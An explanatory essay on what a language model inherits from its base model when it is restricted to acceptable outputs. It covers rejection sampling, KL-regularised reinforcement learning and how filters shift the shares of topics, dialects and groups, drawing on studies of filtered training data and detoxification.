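# What a language model inherits from its base model when it is restricted to acceptable outputs

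## Base models, filters and the restricted distribution

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. The result is called the base model, and it has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Some of its answers are useful and others are false, rude or dangerous, because the writing it was trained on is similarly mixed. Alignment is the work of making such a system behave as people want. One proposal is to remove every unacceptable answer from the base model's distribution and change nothing else. Would the resulting system be aligned?

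Most of the difficulty sits in the words "changed nothing else", which need a definition before anyone can judge the proposal.

### What a base model supplies

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from an enormous corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a toy model that continues "So long and thanks for" with probability 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To produce text, a program draws one of these words at random according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Continuing the multiplication through the special token that marks the end of a text gives the probability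 of a complete answer.

We write p(y|x) for the probability that a base model gives answer y to prompt x. For a given prompt, these probabilities sum to one over all complete answers if generation always stops, which a maximum length can guarantee. The model therefore has a distribution over answers rather than a single answer, and two people who send the same prompt may well get different answers.

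That distribution depends partly on how the program draws tokens. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The 0.44 probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of one half, and to 0.95 at one tenth. A program that always takes the most likely token returns the same text every time, which leaves no range of outputs to restrict. Here p(y|x) means the distribution at temperature one, which keeps the probabilities from pretraining unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin warn that sampling this way picks odd, improbable tokens often enough to produce weird sentences. The restricted distribution still includes those sentences unless weirdness counts as a fault.

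A base model continues a text rather than answering a question as a chatbot does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under a gambling law and some facts about the calendar of 2009. The output of Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then ends. Whether the rambling version is acceptable depends on the constraint, since it passes a rule against harmful content but breaks a rule that answers must keep to the point.

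Prompting closes some of this gap without further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer formats the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, perhaps after a few sample conversations (one early experiment used fourteen), and the base model continues the assistant's side. The model is still only predicting text, but the most likely text is now a helpful reply. When x includes this kind of formatting, it makes sense to speak of a base model's "answers".

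### Rewards, filters and the acceptable set

A reward is a function that gives each text a number, higher for better. In practice the number usually comes from a second model, the reward model, which developers train on pairs of texts that people have compared. A filter returns only yes or no. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but is otherwise free to behave normally. Setting a threshold turns a reward into a filter, but the filter no longer distinguishes a barely passable text from an excellent one.

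The acceptable set, A, contains all the answers to a prompt that pass the filter. The acceptance rate, a, is the probability that a single draw from the base model is in A, which is the sum of p(y|x) over every y in A. Both vary with the prompt. The acceptance rate might be close to one for a request for a cake recipe and much lower for a request for advice on a dangerous drug.

The discussion so far idealises acceptability as a settled fact about each text. Korbak and colleagues report that people who compared texts for two of the early studies of reward-based training agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Those figures concern which of two texts is better, and agreement on plain violations may be higher. Even so, the boundary of A is unclear in practice. Assuming a perfect filter at the outset ensures that any remaining problem has another cause.

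### The restricted distribution

Once the unacceptable answers have gone, the surviving probabilities add up to a and no longer to one. So "change nothing else" cannot be literally true, because the missing probability has to go somewhere. The restricted distribution shares it out in proportion, by dividing every surviving probability by the acceptance rate:

p_A(y|x) = p(y|x) / a for every answer y in A, and zero for every other answer.

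This is the base model conditioned on the answer being acceptable. If the base model never gives an acceptable answer, a is zero and the formula is undefined.

The restricted distribution appears under several names. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman) derives it as a special case of a wider scheme, the case where every constraint applies to single outputs. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "gold model" and treats it as the ideal for any system that must never break a rule. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) targets it for generating test programs and molecules, where the outputs must be both valid and varied. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) generalises the idea into a "conditioning view of alignment",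 in which several training methods all aim at a base model conditioned on evidence about human preferences.

Conditioning the base model on acceptability gives p_A, under which rude answers have zero probability. A prompt that requests politeness conditions the model on the words of the request instead, so rude answers usually keep some probability.

For example, suppose a base model writes short biographies of surgeons, and the filter rejects any that contain, say, a demeaning remark or a made-up scandal.

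| Biography | Base model | Restricted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| About a man, acceptable | 63% | 77.8% |
| About a man, unacceptable | 7% | 0% |
| About a woman, acceptable | 18% | 22.2% |
| About a woman, unacceptable | 12% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

The acceptance rate is 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81. Dividing 0.63 and 0.18 by 0.81 gives the last column, in which 77.8% of the biographies describe men and 22.2% describe women. Each row covers many individual texts, and the probability of every acceptable text is likewise divided by 0.81.

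### Discarding and drawing again

We can sample from the restricted distribution by drawing answers from the base model, checking each one, and keeping the first that passes. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It doesn't require a list of the acceptable answers or the value of a.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix an acceptable answer y. The procedure returns y on the first draw with probability p(y|x). It returns y on the second draw if the first draw fails, which has probability 1 − a, and the second is y, so that route contributes (1 − a) × p(y|x). The third draw contributes (1 − a)² × p(y|x), and so on. The total is

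p(y|x) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = p(y|x) / a,

because the series in brackets sums to 1/a. That is exactly the restricted distribution, with no approximation anywhere. Kim and colleagues reach the same result from the general theorem on rejection sampling.

Because the procedure discards unacceptable draws, it needs 1/a draws on average, where a is the acceptance rate. That is about 1.23 for the surgeons and 100 at an acceptance rate of 1%. Any particular request may take far more, since, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, the number of draws has no guaranteed upper limit. Low acceptance rates are common when the constraint is strict. Parys and colleagues report rates below 1% in many tasks where the output must follow a formal structure, such as the syntax of a programming language.

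Exactness also requires that the draws be independent, that the base model stay the same between them, and that the filter judge finished answers. A service that replaces each rejected draft with a stock refusal, instead of drawing again, samples from a different distribution. In the surgeon example, 19% of its users would receive the refusal, even though the base model may have given it almost no probability. A service that retries but gives up after three failures comes much closer to the exact distribution, because only 0.19³ of requests, about 0.7%, would fail three times.

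*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, describes filtering as the most popular alignment method in production systems. Its statistical name, "rejection sampling", causes confusion because in language-model training, as Lambert explains, the term usually means generating many answers, keeping those that a reward model scores highest, and training the model further on them. That procedure has a different outcome, because keeping the top scorers favours some acceptable answers over others and the further training changes the model itself.

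### Measuring the change

To say how far a new distribution q has moved from the base model, the literature nearly always uses the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

KL(q‖p) = the sum, over all answers y, of q(y|x) × ln[q(y|x) / p(y|x)].

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from q, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under q than under p. It is measured in nats, and is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

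Every answer the restricted distribution can produce is exactly 1/a times as likely as it was under the base model, so its divergence from the base model is ln(1/a). For the surgeons this is ln(1/0.81), or 0.21 nats. At an acceptance rate of 1% it would be 4.6 nats. The divergence is infinite if the order of the two distributions is reversed, because the base model sometimes produces answers that have zero probability under the restricted distribution.

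KL divergence also gives "change nothing else" a precise sense. Many systems never produce an unacceptable answer. One of them, as Kim and colleagues note, returns the same acceptable text every time. Let q be any such system. On the acceptable set p(y|x) equals a × p_A(y|x), and putting that into the definition splits the divergence in two:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_A) + ln(1/a).

The second term is the same for every q. The first is never negative and is zero only when q is the restricted distribution. So among all systems that always satisfy the constraint, the restricted distribution is the single closest to the base model. A system that always returned the same biography of a surgeon, to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million, would also satisfy the filter, but its divergence from the base model would be 13.8 nats. The same measure is used as the penalty in KL-regularised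 reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers while keeping a model near its starting point.

Closeness in this sense is about probabilities, so whether it is desirable depends on the probabilities the base model assigns. The usual worry is that they are biased.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word for at least three things that a filter meets in different ways.

One is a skew in who or what the answers describe. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of training text in which "The professor said that" is followed by "he". A model exposed to enough such sentences may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. In the surgeon example, the base model describes a man 70% of the time. Calling that a skew requires a standard of comparison, such as the actual share of men among surgeons or an even split, and people disagree about which standard is right. Whatever the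 standard, a skew is a property of the whole collection rather than of any single biography, which is why Khalifa and colleagues treat social bias as a matter of statistics over all of a model's outputs.

A framing, by contrast, appears within a single answer, in what the answer puts first, leaves out or treats as normal. A surgeon's biography might open with her three children, call her a "female surgeon" and not mention her operations until the last sentence. Every statement in it could be true and courteous, so a filter for insults and falsehoods would pass it. Although the framing is present in this one text, a reader might notice it only after seeing how biographies of men begin.

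The remaining sense is a preference among equally acceptable answers, meaning only that one of them has a higher probability. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other offers sympathy before giving much the same advice. Both would pass any ordinary filter, yet a base model might make one of them nine times as likely as the other. Many people would call such a preference a bias if the answers recommended two equally good hospitals or defended two reasonable positions on a tax, but nobody would if they differed only in spelling "grey" or "gray".

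These senses sometimes overlap. Small preferences for one acceptable biography over another can add up to a skew towards men across thousands of texts. But one sense can also apply without another. A model could write exactly half of its biographies about women and still introduce every woman in terms of her family.

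## What restriction preserves: the odds between acceptable answers

A preference between two acceptable answers passes through a filter unchanged. Let y and z both belong to the acceptable set, and keep the prompt fixed so that the formulas can omit it. Restriction divides the probability of each answer by the acceptance rate a, so

p_A(y) / p_A(z) = [p(y)/a] / [p(z)/a] = p(y) / p(z).

This ratio is the odds of y against z. The acceptance rate cancels, so the odds are the same whether the filter removes 1% of the base model's answers or 99%. The same is true of groups of acceptable answers, because restriction multiplies each group's total probability by the same factor. The two groups of acceptable surgeon biographies have probabilities of 63% and 18% before restriction and 77.8% and 22.2% after it, so the odds are 3.5 to 1 in both cases.

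Conversely, a system that gives only acceptable answers and keeps the base model's odds between every pair of them must be the restricted distribution. Its probabilities for those answers must all be the same multiple of the base model's, and since they sum to one, that multiple must be 1/a. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describes this distribution as keeping as much of the base model's structure as perfect validity allows.

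Restriction therefore preserves proportions within the acceptable set exactly. If two thirds of the base model's acceptable biographies of women open with the surgeon's family, so will two thirds of the restricted model's biographies of women. Rare answers also stay rare, because restriction multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1/a. An unusually good biography with a base probability of one in a million rises to 1.23 in a million, and even at an acceptance rate of 1% it would reach only one in ten thousand.

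Restriction preserves the odds between acceptable complete answers, but the odds between two possible next words can change, because one word may lead to unacceptable endings more often than the other. If the filter rejects half of the texts that continue with one word and none of those that continue with another, the odds in favour of the second word double.

### The least costly way to satisfy the constraint

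Among all distributions q that give only acceptable answers, the restricted distribution is the closest to the base model, because KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_A) − ln a and the first term is never negative. The proof that it is never negative rests on a property of the natural logarithm: ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p_A(y)/q(y) and averaging over q gives

−KL(q‖p_A) ≤ Σ [p_A(y) − q(y)] ≤ 0,

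where the sum runs over the answers that q can produce. Equality requires q and p_A to agree everywhere. Kim and colleagues and Dymetman both call the restricted distribution by its name from information geometry, the I-projection of the base model.

We can measure how much further changing the odds would move a system from the base model. For the surgeons, the restricted distribution is 0.211 nats from the base model. A system that wrote half of its acceptable biographies about women, and otherwise kept the base model's proportions, would be 0.395 nats away. One that wrote only about men would be 0.462 nats away, and one that wrote only about women would be 1.715 nats away.

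How much this result matters depends on the choice of KL divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratios. A common alternative is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. By that measure, the restricted distribution is 0.19 from the base model, but so is a system that leaves the acceptable biographies of men at 63% and gives all of the missing 19% to acceptable biographies of women, for a split of 63% to 37%. Many distributions tie for closest under total variation, and most of them change the odds. Someone who wants the restricted distribution because it is "closest" therefore needs a reason to compare probabilities by their ratios.

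### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departure

Developers more often train a model against a reward than filter its answers. In reinforcement learning, they sample answers from the model and adjust it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. If the objective is only the average reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on whatever scores highest. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. They attribute losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story-writing and code generation to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the collapse to the objective itself, rather than to too little exploration, which is the usual explanation.

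The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving the base model:

J(q) = (average of r(y) over answers from q) − β × KL(q‖p).

Here r is the reward, and β is a positive number, the penalty for each nat of departure from the base model. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the base model improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

To find the distribution that maximises J, define

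p_β(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[p_β(y)/p(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

J(q) = β ln Z − β × KL(q‖p_β).

The first term is the same for every q. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when q equals p_β, so p_β is the unique optimum. Dymetman and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) both make similar arguments. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one.

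This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of a score and then rescales. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because Z cancels it. Doubling both the rewards and β also has no effect. The rewards affect the result only through the differences between them, divided by β.

In practice, the penalty often measures departure from a reference model that has already had some fine-tuning. The same algebra applies with that model in place of p, so the relevant odds are the reference model's, which may differ from the pretrained model's.

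### The base model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the optimum as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability of each possibility before seeing the evidence. She multiplies each probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior. In this interpretation, the base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior.

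Their appendix gives a case in which this is more than an analogy. Let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive, and let β be 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and the optimum is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Suppose one reply is 9 times as probable as another under the base model, and the first has a 0.5 probability of being inoffensive while the second has 0.9. The posterior odds are 9 × 0.5/0.9, or 5 to 1. If each text is either certainly offensive or certainly inoffensive, the likelihood is always 0 or 1 and the posterior is the restricted distribution.

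For other values of β, the likelihood is raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, one verdict counts as much as the same verdict from ten independent judges, and the 9 to 1 odds in the example become about 1 to 40. Bayes' rule doesn't justify counting the evidence ten times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such settings. It also doesn't yet explain why average reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

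The evidence is also a little odd because it is assumed, whereas ordinary Bayesian evidence is observed. The original paper assumes that the model is optimal for the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, the later thesis, instead assumes that the model is optimal at trading off reward against fit to the prior.

For Korbak and colleagues, the Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from approximating it, so a bad result can come from either step. The reading also shows where the inherited odds come from, since posterior odds are prior odds times a ratio of likelihoods. But it gives no independent reason to trust the prior. If a base model favors one reply 9 to 1, those odds reflect how often such texts follow such prompts in its training data, and a Bayesian with good evidence about which reply was better would want to use that evidence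 too.

### Rewards of one and zero

Now give every acceptable answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Tilting multiplies the probability of each acceptable answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the others alone before rescaling, so Z = 1 − a + a × exp(1/β). Two acceptable answers receive the same factor. Their odds stay at the base model's value for every β, however strong or weak the penalty. The total probability of unacceptable answers is

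(1 − a) / (1 − a + a × exp(1/β)).

For the surgeons, with a = 0.81, the optimum looks like this:

| β | Man, acceptable | Woman, acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 75.4% | 21.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 77.7% | 22.2% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0.001% |
| Restricted distribution | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0% |

Before rounding, the ratio of the first column to the second is 3.5 to 1 in every row. The last column depends heavily on the acceptance rate. At β = 0.5, a prompt that the base model answers acceptably only 1% of the time would still get unacceptable answers 93% of the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the desired share of acceptable answers and calculating β from it. A 90% share requires a β of about 0.23 if 10% of the base model's answers are acceptable, and about 0.45 if 50% are.

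*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the odds stay the same by splitting the penalty, KL(q‖p), into three parts. Let s be the share of acceptable answers under q. The first part is the penalty for moving that share from a to s. The second is the divergence among acceptable answers, weighted by s, and the third is the divergence among unacceptable answers, weighted by 1 − s. A reward of one or zero depends only on s. Changing the odds between acceptable answers adds to the penalty without raising the reward, so the optimum leaves them unchanged.

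The same argument covers any objective that depends on the answers only through s. One example is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − s)^k. Researchers have trained on it because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the pass@k optimum under a KL penalty, which has the same tilted form but with an effective β for each prompt. When k is above one, this β is higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, so training concentrates on problems the model seldom solves. Two correct solutions to the same problem still keep their original odds.

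A correct but uncommon solution therefore gets no special help. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, complain that tilting raises such solutions only in proportion to their initial probability, which can leave them practically out of reach. That follows from the formula. They also say that the formula increasingly concentrates probability on the answers the reference model already favours. With rewards of one and zero, this is true only in percentage points. The gap between the two acceptable groups of biographies widens from 45 points to 55.6, but their ratio does not change. If a trained model's odds shift further towards the common answers, the cause is how training departs from the optimum.

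### As the penalty goes to zero

Dividing the numerator and denominator for an acceptable answer by exp(1/β) gives

p_β(y) = p(y) / [a + (1 − a) × exp(−1/β)].

As β approaches zero, the exponential goes to zero and this tends to p(y)/a. The probability of every unacceptable answer tends to zero, so the limit is the restricted distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) also proves this result. Dymetman adds that KL(p_A‖p_β) goes to zero, but KL(p_β‖p_A) is infinite at every positive β because the optimum still gives each unacceptable answer a small probability.

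Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. With no penalty, every distribution over acceptable answers has an average reward of 1, even one that always repeats the same biography. A small positive β breaks the tie slightly in favour of the restricted distribution. In the surgeon example, the restricted distribution scores 1 − 0.211β and the system that writes only about men scores 1 − 0.462β, so at β = 0.01 the difference is 0.0025. Any positive difference is enough in theory, but in practice training has to detect it among noisy samples.

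### Graded rewards

Most reward models give scores on a continuous scale. Dividing the optimum's probability for y by its probability for z, and taking logarithms, gives

ln[p_β(y)/p_β(z)] = ln[p(y)/p(z)] + [r(y) − r(z)]/β.

The log-odds at the optimum are the base model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the base model makes the blunt reply to the user who is panicking about a presentation nine times as likely as the sympathetic one. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, the sympathetic reply must score 2.2β higher to become equally likely, which is a gap of 0.22 at β = 0.1. At that β, a gap of 0.05 would leave the blunt reply 5.5 times as likely as the sympathetic one, and a gap of 0.5 would make the sympathetic reply about 16 times as likely as the blunt one.

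The odds inherited from the base model carry over unchanged when rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers to a mathematics problem under a checker that reports only right or wrong. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, regard this as a defect of the objective. The inherited odds still matter a good deal when rewards differ by less than about β. They can also matter at larger reward differences when comparing individual long texts, because small differences in probability accumulate over many tokens. If one of two 200-token answers is on average a tenth of a nat per token less likely under the base model, it is 20 nats less likely overall, and at β = 0.1 it needs a reward advantage of 2 to become equally likely.

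When the gap in reward between two answers is many times β, it outweighs the base model's preference between them. For groups of answers, a few high-scoring texts can matter more than a higher average reward. Before rescaling, a group's total probability grows by the average of exp(r/β) over its members, weighted by their base-model probabilities. At β = 0.1, a group grows by a factor of 221 if 1% of its texts, by that weighting, score 1 and the rest score 0, but by a factor of only 148 if every text scores 0.5.

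Dymetman shows that when some answers attain the highest reward, lowering β toward zero leads to the base model conditioned on that reward. With graded rewards, this differs from the base model restricted to all acceptable answers, because acceptable answers with less than the highest reward get probability zero, just as terrible ones do.

Small errors in the reward grow in the same way. Suppose a reward model scores acceptable biographies of men 0.02 higher than equally good biographies of women, a difference that few developers would notice. The original odds of 3.5 to 1 rise to about 4.3 to 1 at β = 0.1 and to about 26 to 1 at β = 0.01. A pass-or-fail reward that treated the two groups alike would have left the odds unchanged.

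## What restriction changes: the share of each topic, dialect and group

Restriction keeps the odds between any two acceptable answers the same, but it raises the share of surgeon biographies about men from 70% to 77.8%. The share rises because the 70% includes unacceptable biographies, which restriction removes. Among the acceptable ones, the share was already 77.8% before restriction.

To state the rule in general, let G be any group of answers to a prompt, let P(G) be its total probability under the base model, and let a_G be its own acceptance rate, the probability that an answer drawn from G is acceptable. The acceptable part of G has probability P(G) × a_G, and restriction divides it by the overall acceptance rate a:

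share of G after restriction = P(G) × a_G / a.

A group therefore grows if its acceptance rate is above the average and shrinks if it is below. For two groups, G and H, the overall rate cancels:

odds of G against H after restriction = odds before × a_G / a_H.

The filter accepts 63 of every 70 biographies of men, a rate of 0.9, and 18 of every 30 biographies of women, a rate of 0.6. The odds that a biography is about a man rather than a woman therefore rise from 7:3 to 3.5:1, a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

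The formula depends on how often a filter accepts each group's texts, but research on unfair classifiers usually reports rejection rates. If a filter rejects 2% of biographies of women and 1% of biographies of men, it lowers the odds that a biography is about a woman rather than a man by about 1%. If it rejects 80% and 40%, it lowers those odds by two thirds, although it still rejects biographies of women twice as often.

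The groups can also be kinds of reply. Suppose 95% of a base model's replies to a question about Judaism discuss the subject and 5% evade it, and suppose the filter wrongly rejects 80% of the discussions and none of the evasions. Evasions then make up 21% of the remaining replies, up from 5%, although the filter contains no instruction to be evasive.

### Real differences and mistaken rejections

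A group's acceptance rate depends both on its texts and on the filter. Let u be the fraction of the group's texts that really are unacceptable, f the fraction of its acceptable texts that the filter wrongly rejects, and m the fraction of its unacceptable texts that the filter misses. Then

a_G = (1 − u) × (1 − f) + u × m.

For a perfect filter, f and m are zero and the acceptance rate is 1 − u. So even a perfect filter shifts the shares whenever a larger fraction of the base model's texts about one group than about another is unacceptable. In the surgeon example, the base model demeans or slanders 40% of the women and 10% of the men. Removing those texts has the odd effect that the model writes about women less often because it used to write about them badly.

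The same shares can also come from a filter that makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of the biographies of each sex are unacceptable, and the filter judges the biographies of men correctly but wrongly rejects a third of the acceptable biographies of women. The acceptance rate for biographies of women is 0.9 × 2/3, which is 0.6 again. Three quarters of the rejected biographies of women were acceptable, so a better filter would restore the split of 70 to 30, whereas it would not change the shares in the original example. Because the shares are the same in both cases, someone has to read the rejected biographies to tell the cases apart.

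A filter that cannot recognise abuse of a group lets that abuse through, which keeps the group's share up. A stable share is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment.

### Two filtered training sets

The clearest measurements come from training data, where researchers can count what a filter removed. The makers of C4, a large corpus of web text, dropped every page that contained a word on a blocklist of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, using a statistical model to guess each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

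The acceptance rates for African American and White-aligned English were thus 0.58 and 0.938, so the blocklist multiplied the odds of African American English relative to White-aligned English by 0.62. African American English made up 0.07% of what remained. Applying the formula in reverse gives a share of 0.11% before the blocklist, which matches the share that *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports from its own count of the unfiltered version. The dialect labels are rough, though. Human annotators found features of African American English in only 23% of the pages that the classifier labeled with the most confidence, and many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rap artists.

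Both causes affected C4. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. Among pages that mentioned an identity, those mentioning sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of these removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. For both words, most of the removed pages were ones the blocklist was meant to catch.

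The blocklist also changed the mix of features within the dialect. Before filtering, *Data Caricatures* most often detected the missing verb in sentences such as "he running". Filtering made this feature much less common relative to other features. Newer filters use trained classifiers rather than word lists, but 13 of the 16 tested in the same study were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

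Restricting the training data of an image generator can have the same effect, which OpenAI tried to reverse in DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. Before training it, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from several hundred million captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test with two versions of an earlier generator, one trained on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

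Caption counts confirmed that the filter was uneven, with the word "woman" becoming 14% rarer and "man" 6% rarer. That multiplies the odds of "woman" against "man" by 0.915 (0.86/0.94), which is far too small a change to explain the shift towards men among the chief executives. If 70% of them had been men before filtering, it would have raised the share only to 72%. Either the filter removed women in business settings at a much higher rate than women in general, or training and sampling exaggerated a small change in the data. OpenAI does not settle which. It suspected that the filter was uneven because the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often and because its classifiers were biased. It had also set the classifiers to miss as few prohibited images as possible. They removed roughly 5% of the collection, and most of those images broke no rule.

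OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of what remains, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and weighted each picture by the odds that it came from the unfiltered one. A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection had odds of 4 to 1, so it counted four times.

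OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would not learn to reproduce the filter. Filtering makes every surviving image more likely by the same factor, so a classifier that reproduced the filter perfectly would give all the survivors the same weight and correct nothing. A weak classifier distinguishes only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and weights each category by about a/a_G, which cancels the change in share given by the group-share formula. With the weights, the 14% reduction shrank to 1%, and the 6% reduction became a 1% increase.

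Reweighted data are no longer restricted data, because the weights change the relative odds of acceptable images. The additional change can be small. In the surgeon example, returning the acceptable biographies to the original 70-to-30 split would add only 0.016 nats to the 0.211 nats from restriction. Reweighting returns a group to its earlier share, so a developer who wants a different share has to impose it as a distributional constraint. For its next model, OpenAI also relaxed the filters. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced bias against generating images of women.

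### Detoxification in 2021

With language models the effect is harder to isolate, because most methods of reducing toxic output do more than restrict the model's outputs. Two studies from 2021 measured the side effects of several such methods, mainly using the model's loss. A model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a model's perplexity on some kind of text rises, the model has become less likely to write it.

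In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. The first method trained the model further on nontoxic comments. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text. The third, GeDi, combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten texts and returned the one a classifier scored least toxic. The researchers then measured perplexity on tweets screened for toxicity. Some of the tweets were in White-Aligned English, some were in African American English, and some mentioned minority identities such as "gay" or "Muslim".

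PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the nontoxic White-Aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification also widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 tweets found that all four methods reduced toxicity but lowered the quality of the writing more when the tweet was in African American English.

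Exact restriction with an accurate filter could not have produced these figures. It multiplies the probability of every nontoxic tweet by the same 1/a, so perplexity on all the nontoxic sets would have fallen slightly. The gap between 2.1 and 4.3 applies to each token, so over a tweet of 20 tokens it changes the odds between a typical White-Aligned tweet and a typical tweet mentioning a minority by a factor of about 1.7 million. Xu and colleagues blame the data behind the methods, a collection of online comments in which toxic labels cluster on African American English and on identity words, because annotators misjudged the dialect and much real abuse is aimed at minorities. They add that some of the general loss of quality probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets.

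Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked with a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on C4. They tried PPLM and two kinds of filtering. To filter the training data, they scored documents with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and trained new models on the documents below a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the corpus. To filter outputs, they drew up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the least toxic of the four if none passed.

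Given 25 continuations of a nontoxic prompt, the original model produced at least one text that the automatic measure classed as toxic 44% of the time, compared with 17% for the model with the strictest training filter and 5% for the original model with output filtering. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that the Perspective classifier still scored above 0.75 to be nontoxic, including a description of an ale with a hint of fennel pollen that scored 0.90. This is partly because, as real toxicity becomes rarer, false positives make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. But the mistakes also had a pattern, and 30.2% of the flagged texts from the most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the original model. When one of the researchers read 50 such continuations,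 32% looked like clear false positives and 34% like real toxicity, with the rest uncertain.

Training on filtered data also made the model worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. Before filtering, its loss was almost the same on sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but a gap opened afterwards. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English, which the model already found harder to predict, than on White-Aligned tweets.

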